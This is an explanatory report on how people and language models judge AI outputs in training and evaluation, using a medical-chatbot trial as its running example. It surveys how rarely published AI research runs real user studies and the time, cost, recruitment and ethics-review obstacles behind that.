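# Human and Model Judges in AI Evaluation and Training, and Why User Studies Are Rare

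## People and models as judges: the basic terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a passage or reply to a message. Many of the requests people make of them have no single correct answer. Unlike a sum, a summary or a piece of medical advice can be good in one respect and bad in another, so someone has to judge the responses to determine which system is better.

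For a long time, people did the judging. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this is slow and expensive, and that raters disagree with one another. Researchers therefore tried automatic metrics, which compare an output with a reference text. These work well enough for translation or short factual questions, but badly for open-ended writing. Language models later became another option, because they can follow written marking instructions and mark as many outputs as the budget allows. A language model used this way is called a model judge, or an "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature.

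Training or evaluation is human-in-the-loop when people's judgements or behaviour determine how a system learns or what score it gets. It is model-in-the-loop when another model supplies the judgements or behaviour in people's place.

"Human" covers two roles here that yield different evidence. A rater scores or compares outputs without depending on them. A user works with the system to reach a goal or make a decision. The role depends on what the person is doing, so the same person can be a rater and a user at different times. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, for instance, a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. Although the panel members were patients, they were raters because none of their own decisions depended on the replies. Ratings alone do not make a user study, regardless of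 who gives them, because a user study has to observe or measure people using a system.

### Training and evaluation

People and models judge outputs at two points, one of which is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce the kind that people prefer. People can't rate every output produced during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer, and use its predictions as the training signal. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that a language model supplies the preferences.

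People still have a role in RLAIF. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's form of RLAIF, people choose a set of principles and a model applies them to outputs, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains. In Anthropic's first version, the model's feedback covered only harmlessness, and people still supplied the preferences about helpfulness, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). "Trained on AI feedback" may therefore describe only part of a system's training. Another kind of training uses no preferences and rewards answers, such as the solution to an equation, that pass an external check. Medical advice seldom comes with such a check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions a project in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether medical answers were right or wrong.

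Judges are also used in evaluation, when someone scores a system that already exists. The same kind of verdict is often used for both training and evaluation. You et al. list model comparison, training rewards and the filtering of training data among the uses of model judges. If developers train a system towards what raters prefer and then grade it by what raters prefer, a high grade shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence about any quality that the raters overlook.

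### An older meaning of "model-in-the-loop"

Earlier papers use the phrase in another sense. In *Beat the AI* (2020), it means that a model takes part while people write test questions, so that the researchers can keep the questions it gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues built a well-known dataset this way in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. A writer received a passage and a target label, then wrote a sentence meant to trick the model into choosing a different label. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's sentence said that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model chose a different label.

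When the model disagreed with the writer, two human verifiers checked whether the writer was right, and a third broke ties. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on about 30% of examples, but verifiers confirmed a model error on only about 18%.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a web platform, *Dynabench*, where people look for examples that a model will get wrong but another person will get right. They proposed using the model's error rate on these attempts to measure how well AI systems perform when they interact with people. The measure is narrower than that, because people on the platform are trying to make the model fail and have no other use for its answers. They are neither raters nor users in the sense above. From here on, this report uses "model-in-the-loop" only in its newer sense, in which a model stands in for a person.

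### One health answer, treated five ways

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a trial in which members of the British public were given written medical scenarios and consulted a chatbot about what to do. Two participants typed very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. This section uses the second reply as an example of what various people and models might do with a chatbot's answer, and assumes that it was fluent and kindly worded, as chatbot replies tend to be.

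A rater reads the dark-room reply next to another reply, perhaps a doctor's, and picks the better one. With a longer questionnaire, the researcher also learns how empathetic or trustworthy the reply seems. Such comparisons produced some of the most quoted figures about medical chatbots. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that evaluators in a study by Ayers and colleagues judged 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22.1% of physicians' answers. But a preference mixes several things together. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* raters gave more credit for empathy to replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who had written them. Raters can also agree strongly about which answer is better while disagreeing about what is wrong with it. The evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*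 preferred physicians' advice on medicines to ChatGPT's almost every time. Their agreement was 0.943 on preference but only 0.486 on which answers contained factual errors (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). The rater's choice also doesn't show whether anyone would actually lie down in the dark.

Alternatively, a group could discuss the reply and rewrite it together. Bean and colleagues used both group discussion and separate judgement to prepare their scenarios, though not to assess chatbot replies. Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers pooled the lists. Discussion produces one agreed answer, while pooling keeps everything that anyone thought of. Discussion could help with the dark-room reply because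 a single doctor who recognises the haemorrhage can explain it to the others, who might outvote that doctor if they rated the reply separately. The researcher gets an improved text and, if someone kept a transcript, the reasons behind it. However, it may remain unclear whether the argument or the seniority of the person making it persuaded the group, and no patient has yet read the new text.

A model judge gets the question, the reply and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool for running such judges. The person running the evaluation writes a criterion and the possible verdicts. The judge first writes a free-form assessment, then uses it to choose a verdict, and finally summarizes the assessment as an explanation. The tool repeats the process with the options in a different order and flags any verdict that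 changes. It can also have the judge compare outputs in pairs. Medical rubrics can be long. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical questions, a judge makes up to 30 "met" or "not met" decisions per answer, and physicians make the same decisions so that the developers can compare the two.

A judge produces a verdict on a text. If the rubric includes "tells the patient to seek emergency care", the dark-room reply fails that item. If the rubric covers only clarity and tone, the reply may score well. An ordinary model judge relies on the material in its prompt and what it learned in training, which You et al. point out may not be enough to determine whether, for example, a dosage matches current prescribing information. Some newer judges can look up such information, but none can look up what the patient did after reading the reply.

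In the fourth treatment, a language model takes the person's place in the conversation. Bean and colleagues told a model to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult the chatbot before answering the same questions as the human participants. A simulated user can reveal things that a single reply cannot, such as whether the chatbot asks about the onset of a headache before recommending a dark room. The researchers get a full transcript and a final decision, but they don't learn what a frightened or distracted person would have left out of the first message, because the model playing the patient has the whole scenario and no symptoms to distract it.

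Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed. In the trial itself, 1,298 adults either used one of three chatbots or relied on whatever they would normally use at home, then chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers could see what people typed, how the chatbot replied and what people decided. But the participants were making decisions about a written case. The one who got the dark-room advice had no haemorrhage, and the trial could not observe anyone's health.

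### Correct, liked, relied on, better off

People often confuse four claims about an answer: that it is correct, that a rater likes it, that a user relies on it, and that the user ends up better off. Raters can like an answer that is not correct. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians assess 150 AI-generated answers to health questions and classed 44% of them as low in accuracy. Lay participants who read a selection of the answers alongside doctors' answers rated the low-accuracy ones about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'. Raters can also prefer one set of answers when both are about equally accurate. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, a small study, experts gave chatbots and urologists similar accuracy ratings (4.5 and 4.6 on average), while five lay volunteers clearly preferred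 the chatbots' replies.

Shekar and colleagues also report that participants were inclined to follow the inaccurate advice, but the questionnaire recorded their intentions rather than their actions. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and reliance is what the person does with its advice. Someone may say they trust a chatbot a great deal and still call the doctor. The desirable kind of reliance, called appropriate reliance, means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the headache case, that means ignoring the chatbot.

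People can also receive correct information and not use it. In Bean and colleagues' trial, chatbots given the full scenario and no user named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When they talked to participants, they mentioned one in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, depending on the model. The participants who used them named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The trial used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether people using them would also do better.

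Whether a chatbot leaves people better off depends on how they would have done without it. A person with a sudden violent headache may follow excellent advice to call an ambulance and gain nothing from the chatbot, because they were about to call one anyway. The trial therefore needed a group without chatbots, and that group chose what to do about as well as the people who had them. The chatbots' standalone score, the result they get when they do the task with no user involved, could not have shown this.

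### Three levels of evaluation

Research on interpretability, which tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people, offers a way to sort such evidence. Researchers in the field then claimed rather freely that their methods produced good explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided the possible tests of that claim into three levels.

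Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real people doing a real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the researcher measures how well doctors diagnose patients with it. A tool that gives homework hints has to raise students' marks on a later test. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, and lay volunteers can replace specialists. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the system will output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a stand-in for quality, such as how few variables a model uses.

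The scheme applies fairly well, though not perfectly, to chatbots. Having a lay rater compare two replies about a headache belongs to the human-grounded level. Using model judges or simulated users belongs to the functionally grounded level, however lifelike the simulated conversation. Bean and colleagues' trial is harder to place. Its participants were members of the public, the intended users of such chatbots, which points to the application-grounded level, but they worked on written cases, which simplify the real task.

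Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in, and also where a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. Researchers usually validate a medical model judge by comparing its ratings with those of experts, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) catalogues the statistics they use. This comparison can show that the judge is a fair substitute for the raters, but no more than that. If the raters would have approved the dark-room reply, a judge that matches them perfectly will approve it too. Only a test at the application-grounded level would reveal what users do with the reply, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language systems that adopts the same three levels, reports that researchers in its field rarely run one.

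## How often published AI research tests systems with people

Several groups have counted how often researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

They spent three months with a professional librarian designing a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. The search looked for titles and abstracts in which a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" stands next to "AI" or "machine learning", and it returned 18,254 papers. A narrower search also required a word for a person followed by a word for a test, as in "user evaluation", "human feedback" or "end-user interview". Only 253 papers met that condition. Three people scored each one, and the team set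 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some kind of study with people and 109 did not. The headline figure divides the 128 by everything the broad search returned:

128 ÷ 18,254 = 0.007, or 0.7%

Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

### Testing the 0.7%

The calculation treats 18,001 papers as having no human study, although nobody on the team read them. Most of them probably had none, but the search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with forty doctors" would have counted as untested. Other reviewers have found more studies than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) covered 206 peer-reviewed papers with user studies, and Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed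 607 in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. The searches differ, so 607 can't simply replace 128 in the calculation, but if it did the result would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times theirs, the share would be only 7%.

The denominator has a different problem. Many of the 18,254 papers may claim no benefit to users. The search would match a legal essay about transparent AI, or a chemistry paper in which researchers used an explanation method to find out which molecular features matter and could check the answer against chemistry. Suh and colleagues acknowledge such scientific work but think it is a small minority. They also removed off-topic papers from the total at the rate they had found among the 253, which left the result at about 0.7%. That adjustment assumes that papers mentioning tests with people are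 off topic as often as papers that don't, and there is no particular reason to believe this.

A fairer measure would take only the papers whose authors claim that an explanation will help some group of people do something, such as helping radiologists catch a wrong diagnosis or developers find a bug, and calculate the share whose authors tested that claim with such people. Someone would have to read the full papers to find those tests. Of the 237 on-topic papers, 54% reported a human study, but a high share was almost certain because these papers were selected for using the vocabulary of testing with people in their titles or abstracts. The fairer figure presumably lies somewhere between 0.7% and 54%, a range too wide to be much help.

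For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. It found that 11% of the papers claimed to have run a user study with real people, with little variation between conferences. A larger share, 56%, claimed to have tested faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does, which researchers can test without involving anyone else. To check the language model's work, the team answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with it on 88% of them. This is a small check, and a few wrong answers in every hundred would noticeably change the 11% figure.

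Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods presented as useful to somebody, and exempt research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding. Their 617 papers still include such research. About 19% were primarily about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs inside. If we remove all of those and assume that none had a user study, the share with user studies among the rest rises to about 14% (11 out of 81). User studies are therefore still rare even after this reasonable exemption. This correction is rough, because some researchers who study internals also promise practical benefits and some of the remaining papers promise none. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, adds that the team's only criterion for counting a paper as part of the field was how its authors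 described their work.

The choice of conferences also affects the result. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they note that user studies are more common. They ran the same questions on smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language technology conference in 2025, and found user studies in 19% and 20% of explainability papers. At the language technology conference, 14% claimed to have simulated a user study, compared with 4% at the machine learning conferences. An older review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found tests with users in one in five of 300 papers from top AI conferences. For explainability papers at AI conferences, a figure between a tenth and a fifth is therefore more defensible than 0.7%, though still low for a field that exists to make systems understandable to people.

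### Studies that settle little

A user study may not reveal much. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the studies in the 607 papers they reviewed fell short on basic points of design and reporting: comparing results with a baseline, including a placebo explanation, discussing limitations, giving enough information to reproduce the work, and reflecting real users and settings.

To test a tool that reads X-rays and highlights the area behind its diagnosis, researchers can compare doctors who see the highlights with doctors who use the tool without them. The second group is the baseline, like the group without chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial. The doctors who see highlights may still rate the tool higher simply because people like getting an explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that is not obviously false will satisfy users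 more than no explanation. Researchers can control for this with a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information, such as a highlight on a random area. Only an improvement over the placebo counts in favour of the explanation's content.

The 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found had similar weaknesses. Thirteen of the papers did not give the number of participants. Many researchers recruited college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts, and some of those who did find experts had only two or three. Many studies only asked people whether an output was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was clearly bad. People who answer such questions are raters rather than users, so 128 is too high a count of user studies, even though the narrow search terms missed some human studies.

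Researchers also don't usually explain how they chose their number of participants. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* reviewed 206 papers, of which 170 (82.5%) gave no justification. This matters most when a study finds no difference between two groups, because readers need to know whether it had enough participants to detect one.

### Safety evaluations

Literature reviews outside explainability have often drawn the line between raters and users differently, or not drawn it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 review by Weidinger and colleagues, does draw it. The review covers the safety tests then available for systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and distinguishes three layers of evaluation. Capability tests examine what a system can output, human interaction tests examine what happens when people use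 it, and systemic impact tests examine its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

One of the review's examples is dangerous biological information. At the capability layer, an evaluator checks whether the system will produce it. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator might measure how likely people are to follow the system's instructions and unintentionally assemble a dangerous compound, for example while using the system as a laboratory assistant. At the systemic layer, someone would model how the resulting hazard could spread.

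In this scheme, having people label a system's outputs as harmful belongs to the capability layer. A developer can therefore employ hundreds of raters and still have no evidence about human interaction, because Weidinger and colleagues hold that such evidence always requires human participants. They concluded that the safety tests of the time had significant gaps, including a focus on text over images, audio and video. They also considered simulated participants too immature to support responsible decisions. The review predates most current systems, so it is better evidence of how the field looked in 2023 than of how developers test now.

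### Raters and model judges in language technology

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) started with 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three language models voted on whether each paper dealt with generating text and how it evaluated the results, and another model checked their answers. The team then narrowed the set to the 30 most common tasks with open-ended output, which left 3,334 papers. Among these, the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period. The share using model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation for the first time.

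The same data make it doubtful that model judges are replacing human evaluation. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as those without. The type of task made a larger difference. Papers on translation and question answering were about half as likely to include human evaluation as papers on other tasks. Human evaluation probably did decline modestly over time. After these adjustments, a paper from 2025 was 0.86 times as likely to include it as one from 2020, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.00.

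Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, counted a narrower set of papers, those on long-form generation, which excludes translation and computer code. They selected these from 9,172 papers at language technology conferences between 2023 and 2025, using keywords and then a vote among three language models. Of the 3,620 papers selected, 1,891 included human evaluation. The totals below add up their conference figures by year.

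| Year | All papers | Long-form papers | Long-form papers with human evaluation | Share of long-form papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,314 | 731 | 446 | 61% | 19% |
| 2024 | 2,810 | 871 | 573 | 66% | 20% |
| 2025 | 4,048 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% | 22% |

Mei and colleagues report that human evaluation is declining as a share of long-form papers. But the number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled, and their share of all papers rose slightly. The number of researchers working on long-form generation grew most, and the newer papers included human evaluation less often. The totals are somewhat too high. When the team checked 356 of the selected papers by hand, 72 did not meet the criteria.

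The share of papers that check model judges against people also depends on which papers are counted. Yang and colleagues write that fewer than 8% of papers compare a model judge with human ratings. That is 254 of all 3,334 papers, including those from years when hardly anyone used a model judge and there was nothing to compare. Among the 679 papers that did use one, the share is 37%, so most still included no such comparison. Many could easily have included one, since 179 papers used both people and a model judge without comparing them, and in about three quarters of these, both had scored at least one of the same qualities.

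Both teams counted raters rather than users, so neither review shows how often researchers across language technology run real user studies. The distinction matters even for chatbots, since dialogue and interactive systems were the most common type of task among the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues analysed by hand. The median number of raters was three in the papers that reported it, and 23% of papers did not. None used a power analysis to calculate how many judgements they needed to detect a difference of a given size. Of the papers that described their raters, 13% had used the paper's own authors.

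These figures measure how often papers test systems with people, not the reasons or the consequences. The drop in 2025 would look the same whether researchers had stopped paying raters to save money or newcomers to long-form generation had never planned to hire any. Some of the 109 explainability papers without a human study may describe methods that help people a great deal, but a count of papers can't identify them.

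## Why user studies are rare

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or AI ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, to learn why researchers so often leave people out of their studies. Thirty-two respondents came from technical fields such as model evaluation, 26 from sociotechnical fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction, 25 from governance, and 10 from normative fields, mostly philosophy.

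The survey covered "human research", a wider category than user studies that includes any collection of new data from people, even interviews in which nobody uses an AI system. The problems with time, money and recruitment that respondents reported are probably worse for user studies, which need a working system and a realistic task as well as participants.

### What researchers say stops them

Respondents rated how severely twelve obstacles had affected their ability to do human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

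| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of access to participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to run such a study | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 |
| Preference for leaving the work to other disciplines | 1.3 |
| Doubts that the method fits the research goal | 1.3 |
| Doubts that human studies are robust or useful | 1.2 |
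| Concerns about publication | 1.0 |
| Difficulty complying with ethics rules | 1.0 |
| Concerns about career | 0.9 |

Practical obstacles rank first, well above doubts about the value of human research. Bo and colleagues also compared how often respondents did various kinds of human research with how much they would like to include them in their work. Aspiration exceeded practice in every discipline and for every kind of study. However, the question about aspiration also asked how relevant or useful the methods would be, so respondents could rate a method highly without intending to use it. Researchers evidently see value in work they aren't doing, but these answers don't show how many would do it if they had funding. Respondents also preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies, which makes the time problem worse. One interviewee thought fieldwork might take ten times as long,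 even for a smaller study.

Sociotechnical and technical researchers differ less than one might expect in how much they favour methods that involve people. Respondents rated the usefulness of several methods, some involving people and some not, for each of four risks: programmers losing their skills, small languages disappearing, biased decisions and human extinction. For a serious risk that is already materialising, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others. Technical researchers had the same preference, but 0.32 points weaker. The preference shrank by 0.38 points for less serious risks and by 0.33 for more distant ones. For a minor and distant risk, these estimates add up to almost no preference among sociotechnical researchers (0.03) and a slight preference for methods without people among technical researchers (−0.29).

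Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers value human methods less than sociotechnical researchers do. They conclude that technical researchers undervalue these methods, but the difference could also mean that sociotechnical researchers overvalue them. A lower rating may even be sensible for distant risks, because nobody can observe people using a system that doesn't exist yet.

The sample has obvious limits. Most respondents came through the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI or the team's own contacts. Nine in ten worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry. The interviewees volunteered, so they probably liked human research already. Bo and colleagues reason that sceptics are missing from the sample, so the true differences between disciplines are larger than they measured. That is plausible, but missing sceptics would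 also make the field look more enthusiastic about human research than it is, and would lower the ratings for doubts about its usefulness.

### What a study costs

Paying participants can be cheap. Bean and colleagues paid the 1,298 people in their medical trial £2.25 each, about £2,920 in total. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways for people to control an AI agent, a program that acts for them in email, calendars and payments. Yan collected 121 submissions in two days in August 2026 and paid $10 for each, or $1,210 in total.

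Two of Bo and colleagues' interviewees gave figures that suggest a much larger cost gap between research with and without human participants. One had a complete proposal for a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. The comparison is uneven because the neuroscience study is an expensive example of research with people, while the computational paper is a typical example of research without them. Yan's payments to participants came to only slightly more than the interviewee's figure for a computational paper.

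Payments are the easiest cost to report and often one of the smaller ones. Neither £2,920 nor $1,210 includes the salaries of the people who designed the study, built the software and analysed the results. The medical trial also took seven doctors' time. The estimate for a computational paper presumably leaves out salaries too, so a fair comparison would count weeks of work, but no interviewee gave such a count. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a few months of work on a benchmark produces a good result and the project is then finished. This fits the survey, where lack of time rated higher than lack of money.

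Specialists cost far more than members of the public. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, paid experienced programmers $150 an hour in one experiment and $50 an hour in a second (METR, 2026). The total Yan paid participants would cover eight hours of a programmer's work at the higher rate and 24 at the lower. Yan's participants earned about $55 an hour, slightly more than the programmers in the second experiment, but each was needed for only about 11 minutes.

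Uplift studies are trials that compare people who have an AI system with people who don't, to measure what the system adds. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies. One had recruited law students for a study of legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot would help a terrorist can't recruit terrorists, so they have to recruit students or scientists, whose motives and constraints are different.

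User studies in a laboratory take additional time, staff and equipment. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to introduce a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Half could use an OpenAI model and the internet, and half could use only the internet. A technician first had to confirm that the three-day procedure worked, and observers watched the participants for safety. Specialists helped those who got stuck, and the team checked the final samples with a mass spectrometer. The researchers estimate that designing, approving, running and interpreting such a study could take weeks to months, and conclude that it is not viable for every new release of an AI system.

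The medical trial appeared in a journal about sixteen months after data collection ended. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and released a preprint in April 2025. The journal received the paper on 4 May, accepted it on 22 October and published it in February 2026. A computational paper can spend just as long at a journal, but its authors can rerun their tests on newer models while they wait.

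### Changing systems and unwilling control groups

Rerunning a trial means recruiting new participants. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that reviewers may ask why a study didn't include some other model, as if researchers could rerun it like a benchmark. By the time a trial is published, readers may want to know about a model it didn't test.

Developers may also update a chatbot's model, safety filters or tools during a study without announcing it. A researcher planning a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at the same time, the trial can still measure the effect of having a changing product over that period. If only some participants get the new version, the average result may not describe the effect of either version. Developers could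 prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends, but researchers depend on their cooperation.

A trial also needs some people to work without AI, and METR has found this increasingly hard to arrange. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Participants listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

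More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has one such task and five others that each take four hours without AI and 3.6 with it. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 20. If the programmer holds back the longest task, the researchers measure a drop from 20 hours to 18, which is a saving of 10% instead of 50%.

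AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included the possibility that AI made people slower. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but calls the data very weak evidence of its size. Some programmers may have declined because of the lower hourly rate, but based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

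In February 2026 METR said it was changing the design of its experiment. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop programmers from withholding any, but they would no longer be doing their own work. METR could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but anyone unwilling to give up AI entirely would not take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. METR also plans to continue with observational data and questionnaires, both of which involve users, and with tests of AI agents working alone.

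People in a control group who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Participants in an AI study can open a chatbot in another window, and as AI spreads through everyday software they may use it without meaning to. If AI helps with the task, this use improves the control group's results and makes the measured benefit of AI smaller. Researchers can monitor participants, lend them restricted laptops or let them admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Paying for good performance makes the work more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

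Online recruitment also attracts fraud. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had to recruit several times after scammers answered an advertisement for people with very specific qualifications. Chatbots make this kind of fraud easier because they can supply plausible answers for almost anyone. Genuine participants also use chatbots to save effort, so a model may have produced part of the data they provide. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. Studies that record what people do are somewhat better protected than questionnaires, at least until AI agents routinely take part in such studies too.

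### Consent and ethics review

In Bo and colleagues' survey, complying with ethics rules had an average rating of only 1.0, but technical researchers rated it 1.6 and sociotechnical researchers 0.7. Sociotechnical researchers do human research more often, so they may know the procedure better. They may also work in places that make compliance easier.

At a university, a committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) usually has to approve a study before researchers can recruit participants. It considers whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to, whether they can withdraw and whether the likely benefits justify the risks. A substantial change to the plan usually requires another review. One interviewee said that the wait can interrupt a project. In AI research, the developer may also replace the model during the wait. Ethics review can therefore contribute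 to the lack of time, the top-ranked obstacle, even when it ranks low itself.

Many companies and non-profits have no review board. Three interviewees who worked at such organisations said this made human research harder, particularly on risky subjects. One of them funds fellowships for university students so that a university can oversee the work. Yan also had no access to a board and ran the study without formal review. Participants gave consent after reading a description of the study, could stop by closing the page, and supervised a scripted simulation that touched no real accounts. This arrangement was probably adequate for a low-risk task, but it would be much harder to defend for a study of people who consult a chatbot during a mental health crisis.

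American researchers don't always need a review board's approval, because the main federal regulation on human research, the Common Rule, applies chiefly to research that the government conducts or funds. Romero-Severson and colleagues had approval from their laboratory's board. They note that studies without federal money may not require approval, but recommend seeking it anyway to establish that the research is legitimate. An organisation without a board may therefore run a study sooner, or may not run it at all if it is cautious.

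Reviewers have to consider physical risks as well as consent. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a laboratory task for beginners must remain safe even if they make any likely mistake. The medical trial avoided most of the risk by giving participants written cases. If participants had really had sudden violent headaches, the researchers would have needed a way to intervene before anyone followed the advice to lie down in a dark room.

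It is less clear whether raters count as research subjects. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) discusses the Common Rule's definition of a subject as someone about whom an investigator obtains information. A rater who picks the better of two replies supplies information about the replies, so a researcher can argue that the definition doesn't apply. But if the researcher wants to know whether older and younger raters choose differently, the same choices are information about the raters. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language technology conferences, distinguishes annotators from human subjects in its checklist for authors. McKee favours counting crowd workers as subjects, partly because this would give them protection and oversight. Some of them have to read disturbing material, and some may be training systems that will replace them. If raters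 don't count as subjects, a researcher in a hurry has one more reason to hire them instead of studying users.

McKee also used a language model to examine papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. About 9% had collected original data from people. Of these, 25.8% reported independent ethics review, 17.5% reported obtaining consent and 24.6% reported paying participants. Authors may have done these things without mentioning them, so the figures measure only what the papers reported. At NeurIPS, 53.6% of the papers with human data mentioned ethics review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021 that asks authors about ethics review and pay, which probably explains part of the difference.

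In a notorious 2012 experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users for a week without telling them. It showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether the mood of their own posts would change. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 and treated users' acceptance of Facebook's terms as consent. Cornell University, where one of them worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment. Two of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed cited the experiment as an ethical failure.

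Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape victim. An ethics committee at the university had seen the plan and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

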